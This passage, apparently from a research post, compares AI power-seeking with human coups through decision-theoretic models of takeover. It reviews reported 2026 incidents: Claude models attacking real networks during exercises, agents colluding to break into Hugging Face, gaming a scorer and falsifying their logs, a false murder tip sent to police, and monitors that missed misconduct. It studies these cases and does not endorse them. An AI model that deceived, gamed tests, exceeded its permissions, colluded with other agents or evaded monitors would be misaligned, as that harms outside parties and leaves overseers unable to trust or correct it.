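Tarsney leaves open how likely a random agent is to seek power when the odds are poor and it has much to lose, but a simple case can be calculated. Suppose that success lets the AI bring about its favourite outcome, which it values at 1, and that the values of failing and of carrying on as before are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. Among AIs that would rather carry on than fail, the lowest chance of success at which they would seek power is spread evenly from 0% to 100%. A 10% chance would tempt a tenth of them, and a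 90% chance nine-tenths. Given the colonel's opportunities, such AIs would act on 20% of them and succeed in a third of those attempts.

That calculation depends on the assumption that an AI's goals are random, but developers don't choose them at random. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that even if power would help an AI, we can't conclude that the AI would pursue it, let alone to the point of disempowering humanity. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

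In the colonel's example, S would be greater than B for an AI like this, because it prefers the present arrangement to success. If S is 6 and B is 5, the threshold is 113%, so the AI would not act even if it were certain to win.

Thorstad also criticises a well-known theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues that other arguments about power-seeking build on. Roughly, the theorem is that avoiding shutdown is the best policy for most goals, because shutdown is a single state with no way out, while staying on leaves many states open. Turner and colleagues determine what holds for "most" goals by swapping the rewards between states and counting how many of the resulting goals make each choice best.

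Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which the AI can only do something like count sheep. With enough such states, the same reasoning implies that most AIs would choose to enter that network and never leave. If that seems absurd because the states are much alike to the AI, then counting states was also a poor way to predict what it would do about shutdown. Thorstad also points out that a person who helps an old lady across the street is not lucky to have avoided the many possible sets of values that favour robbing her. Upbringing made those values unlikely, and training might do the same for an AI.

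The objection to counting seems right to me as far as it goes, but Thorstad's evidence that training will succeed is weaker.

Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. A chat answer is weak evidence of what a system would do if it were working on its own and had a real opportunity. Thorstad's main conclusion is more modest, that the leading arguments fail to show that AIs would seize power, which leaves open whether some would.

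If few AIs want power, attempts will be rare, but those that happen may succeed just as often. Suppose that 99 AIs in a hundred would never try to take power, however good the odds, and that the rest are all patient. The success rate per opportunity falls from 0.13% to 0.0013%, while the success rate per attempt stays at 84%. Thorstad's objection therefore affects estimates of how often AIs would try, but hardly changes how likely an attempt is to succeed.

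In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) asks when an AI that wants to keep running would fight to avoid shutdown. The AI earns one unit of reward per time step while it runs, and it values each step slightly less than the one before. If it cooperates, people may shut it down at any step. If it takes over, it incurs a one-time penalty and can never be shut down afterward.

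With a discount factor of 0.99, meaning each step is worth 99% of the previous one, and a 1% risk of shutdown per step, cooperation is worth about 50 units. Takeover is worth 99 units minus whatever the AI loses by taking over, so the AI takes over if it would lose less than about 49 units. A less patient AI, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10% risk of shutdown per step, takes over only if it would lose less than about 3.7 units.

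Saklakov assumes that takeover always works and that the AI gains nothing by waiting for a better moment, so the model can't provide a success rate. But a chance of failure is easy to add. If a failed takeover ends in shutdown and trying has no other downside, the AI acts only when 99 times its chance of success exceeds the value of cooperation. The table keeps the discount factor at 0.99.

| Risk of shutdown per step | Value of cooperating | Lowest chance at which the AI acts |
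|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91 | 92% |
| 1% | 50 | 51% |
| 10% | 9 | 9% |

In Saklakov's version, the AI would take over in all three cases, because takeover is certain to succeed and the AI loses nothing by trying. If takeover can fail, an AI that people rarely shut down needs very good odds before it will try, while one that expects to be shut down soon will try even at poor odds.

Saklakov also argues that if an AI would gain by taking over, people who know this will try to shut it down first, and no stable peace is possible. When takeover can fail, peace is possible in more cases, because an AI with a 40% chance of success would rather cooperate and accept a 1% risk of shutdown than fight. But if people's fears lead them to raise that risk to 10%, the same AI will fight. Rulers who purge their officers face much the same problem, as Sharif found in Pakistan. However, developers may be able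 to shut down an AI completely before it can react, whereas a dismissed general still has allies in the army.

### Discarding human rates or keeping them as a weak prior

There is a good case for ignoring the human success rate. In the examples above, the AI's success rate per attempt ranges from 24% to 91%, depending on what it expects and what it can do. The human rate doesn't help to choose between these figures, and it is neither a lower nor an upper limit. Someone who starts at 50% and adjusts a little may end up far from the truth while believing that the estimate rests on 491 real cases.

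The rarity of human attempts is just as hard to apply to an AI. According to a comment on Carlsmith's framework, there would have been many more violent takeovers in history if powerful agents with different values naturally tried to overthrow each other. This is some evidence that differing values alone don't lead to war. But people may have held back because they seldom had good odds, and if so, their restraint is little evidence of how an AI with good odds would act.

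The argument for keeping human rates is that the alternative is often a guess. Freitas-Groff cites forecasting research suggesting that people do better when they start from past cases and then adjust, even if those cases feel like a poor match. Critics reply that each side picks the past cases that suit it. Freitas-Groff accepts that this happens, but thinks comparing cases still shows which ones someone must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. For example, the risk from AI looks worse the more weight one gives to what humans did to other species.

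A forecaster could reasonably compromise by keeping the human rate but giving it very little weight. They could count the whole record of coups as just two AI attempts, one successful and one failed. The estimate would still start at 50%, but three failed AI attempts would lower it to 20%. If the forecaster gave each of the 491 coup attempts the same weight as an AI attempt, three failures would lower the estimate only from 49.9% to 49.6%, which is far too small a change given how different an AI is from human plotters.

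Even the more flexible forecaster could go wrong, because the first failures would probably come from threatened or overconfident AIs. Three failures by AIs that acted on a 5% chance are weak evidence about an AI that is waiting for an 80% chance. The forecaster would need to know why each AI acted when it did.

This compromise works only for success per attempt. The human rate per opportunity, about 2% per country-year, depends so heavily on how rarely officers want to rebel that it is hardly useful for AI, even as a starting point.

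Some findings about what happens after a coup begins may apply to an AI better than the overall success rate does, because they depend less on who chose to act. If an AI needed soldiers to carry out its orders, its success would depend on whether each soldier expected the others to obey, as Singh argues for human plotters. Rival forces outside its control might also stop it, as presidential guards sometimes stop coups led by colonels. If the AI controlled the weapons directly, neither finding would help much in estimating its odds.

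## Whether AI systems act only when the odds are good

The patient AI in the earlier tables wins 84% of its attempts because it waits for a good chance. So far, we can only test whether real systems are that selective by looking at offences smaller than seizing power, such as cheating on tests and breaking into computers. Several such cases, involving test scores and assigned tasks, came to light in 2026. But a system that is careless about a score might still be careful when more is at stake.

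### What a calculating cheat would do

Suppose an AI earns one point for passing a test. Honest work passes with probability h, an unnoticed cheat always passes, and being caught costs c points. If the chance of being caught is d, cheating is worth (1 − d) − dc. This beats honest work when

d < (1 − h) ÷ (1 + c)

| Chance of passing honestly | Cost of being caught | Cheating pays if the chance of being caught is below |
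|---|---|---|
| 60% | None beyond failing | 40% |
| 60% | One point | 20% |
| 0% | None beyond failing | 100% |
| 0% | One point | 50% |

An experimenter could tell a model different chances of being caught and count how often it cheats. A model that weighs its odds should stop cheating near the point where the risk outweighs the gain, and that point should move when the penalty changes. A model that ignores the odds should cheat about as often at a 5% chance of being caught as at 95%. Impossible tasks, as in the third row, could mislead the experimenter, because even a model that weighs its odds perfectly would cheat on them at almost any chance of being caught. Such a model is in the same position as an officer who expects to be arrested next week whether or not he attempts a coup.

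### Experiments on Claude

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published experiments in September 2026 that varied how real a target looked and whether anyone had authorised an attack on it. The experiments came after four incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts said that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

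In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic reran the model from several points in the record with edited evidence. When the evidence of a real network was clearer, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked about as readily as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the preceding work, were much more likely to read it as real.

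This looks like poor judgement, but it differs from the error of plotters who overrate every chance by 20 percentage points. The model seems to make this error because of the task itself, interpreting the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Better information hardly helped, though it would correct an ordinary mistake.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. It was responding to whether it had permission, so we can learn little from this about how it would respond to the odds of success.

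A third model, used only inside Anthropic, attacked outside systems and stopped when it identified them as real. In most reruns it carried on. The one real-world run therefore made the model look more likely to stop than it was, and a list of incidents would contain only that run.

In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. So it may adjust what it says to suit its audience, though the test covered only its answers to questions, not how it decides whether to attack.

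Anthropic also simulated the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of trials, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. Because Anthropic set up every trial, these are rates per opportunity. But the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. The 30% rate may therefore reflect good judgement about tests rather than recklessness, and it doesn't reliably predict what these models would do on a real network.

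### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. An agent here is one copy of a model working on its own task. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what three investigators found during six days at OpenAI. Two were staff of METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and one was from the safety organisation Redwood Research.

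OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test called ExploitGym. Its designers estimated that 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible to solve in the permitted way. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

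That 90% applies to agents that had already found the board, usually after concluding that their task was impossible. If OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were 3.5% of them. We can't tell how many of the others would have joined if they had found the board.

METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most had several motives.

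| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about or reaching the automated scorer | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared computers or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail, but the first row fits what the agents had been discussing for days. The agents wanted to pass tasks they could not solve and thought the scorer was preventing them.

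The agents' behavior toward the scorer resembles strategic selection. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had a universal way to cheat within four hours. Many held back because they believed the scorer would examine how they had got their answers and disqualify them. They looked for a safer way to cheat, much as coup plotters wait for more troops to join them.

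But the agents underestimated their chances. OpenAI's version of the test included no such check, so according to METR they could have got a perfect score by submitting the answers they already had. In the threshold model, plotters who underestimate their chances mostly don't act. These agents instead attacked another company to get information, so their pessimism about detection made the damage worse.

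A few agents estimated the odds before making a choice. One dropped its plan to add a risky experiment to its final submission because it estimated that the experiment would help in less than 5% of cases and might ruin its task in more than 20%. Others agreed to experiments that would probably end their own runs, often because they already expected disqualification. One that still had a very large budget left hesitated, then agreed after concluding that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". In the terms of the colonel's example, S had fallen, so the agent accepted worse odds.

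METR found that the agents often reasoned about automated security checks, usually when a check blocked their next step, but only rarely and weakly about whether a person might notice. Many knew that the attack was outside their task. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did.

Many of these agents took risks to help others that would still be running after they had stopped, and discovery would have hurt those others too. Their behavior is therefore hard to explain by short runs alone, though an agent whose run will end within days might reasonably ignore people who will investigate weeks later. The agents also did not keep their activity quiet. A few days earlier, heavy traffic from agents misusing the same internal system had caused an outage and set off a security investigation. Most of the evidence is consistent with the agents not calculating the risk of human detection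 at all.

The attack also spread the way we would expect from Singh's account of coups. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part before one of them confirmed a way into Hugging Face's files, and more than 90% were taking part soon afterwards. The agents that joined then may have been responding sensibly to better odds, or imitating the others. One agent's reason was "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

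We should not count the 700 agents' choices as separate decisions, because about 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single unreleased OpenAI research model, and they shared the same false belief about the scorer. They were overconfident in the same way, so their errors largely did not cancel out as those of independent plotters would.

When agents held back, they sometimes did so for ethical reasons. One refused to join what it called malicious activity. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of some private data, and the agent that had proposed the plan complied. METR found that such ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did.

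### A false tip about a murder

The incidents described in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) were smaller. The report groups them into four kinds: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data that required a fee or an access token, and getting around limits on a browsing tool. Some involved websites of US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

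The best-documented case began on 18 July, when Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On one page, the Philadelphia police asked for information about an unsolved murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained none. The model's instructions forbade purchases, new accounts and destructive submissions, but did not rule out sending forms.

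Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, and that they then found the tip in their records, marked as spam. The police criticised the company for the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

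Careful selection is a poor explanation here, because the model had nothing obvious to gain from a false tip. It seems to have filled in the form simply because it was on the page. Most of the other cases fit what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task as given. A persistent system may still prefer methods that are likely to work, but nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that the system weighs the gain against the consequences of being caught.

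### Which incidents come to light

All these cases are known because somebody detected them. Suppose that AI systems break the rules 100 times, 80 times carelessly and 20 times after weighing the odds of discovery. If ordinary monitoring catches 90% of the careless cases and 10% of the careful ones, the record will contain 72 careless cases and 2 careful ones. A reader of that record would conclude that AI systems almost never weigh the odds, although they did so in one case out of five.

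However, an action can escape notice without being careful. The Philadelphia tip went unnoticed for ten weeks because it landed among spam, and the model had done nothing to conceal it.

AI companies can also keep transcripts, a source that historians of coups lack. Transcripts record what a model did and much of the reasoning it wrote down, including plans it considered and dropped. If a search of old transcripts in the invented example found every careless case and half of the careful ones, the share of careful cases in the record would rise from 3% to 11%, still little more than half of the true 20%.

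Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four cybersecurity incidents. It missed a batch of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered that batch in August while collecting material for METR, and it contained the fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious.

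This is good evidence that few other incidents of that kind remain undiscovered in Anthropic's files. But the wider search began by looking for signs of internet access, so it could have missed misconduct confined to the company's own systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another review, of recent internal tests. That review found no model breaking out of Anthropic's own isolation software, but it did find models using gaps that people had left open by mistake.

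Automated reviewers can also miss an incident when the model's reasoning makes it seem harmless. Anthropic tested new monitors, which read a model's reasoning, on the three incidents it had studied closely. They missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's references to a simulation led them to classify its actions as harmless. Records compiled this way may therefore omit some cases in which a model showed bad judgement, as well as some in which it was careful.

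Outside investigators narrow the gap further when they get enough data. METR's team first worked with transcripts covering roughly 30% of the relevant activity, chosen mainly by searching for signs of intrusion. A later set raised the coverage to just over 90%. The investigators learned only then that agents had falsified parts of their own activity records, in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The falsifications they found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning about them concerned the automated scorer. The investigators may have missed subtler ones. They also relied heavily on an OpenAI model to read the transcripts, and other copies of that model had taken part in the attack.

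METR's findings also depend on what each company lets it examine. OpenAI's agreement with METR did not cover whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern. It also excluded the unsanctioned message boards that agents had used in training since May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Anthropic has given METR an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period of its incidents. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants all those companies to log such cases systematically.

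Even complete logs would contain little evidence about an AI that, like the patient one, was waiting for a much better opportunity. In most of the 481 million transcripts, the model presumably had no chance of taking power, and a model that declined to act may not have written down why. Experiments that vary the stated chance of being caught avoid part of this problem, because the experimenter sees every trial, including those in which the model does nothing. Their results would still be misleading if the model recognised the test and behaved differently because of it.
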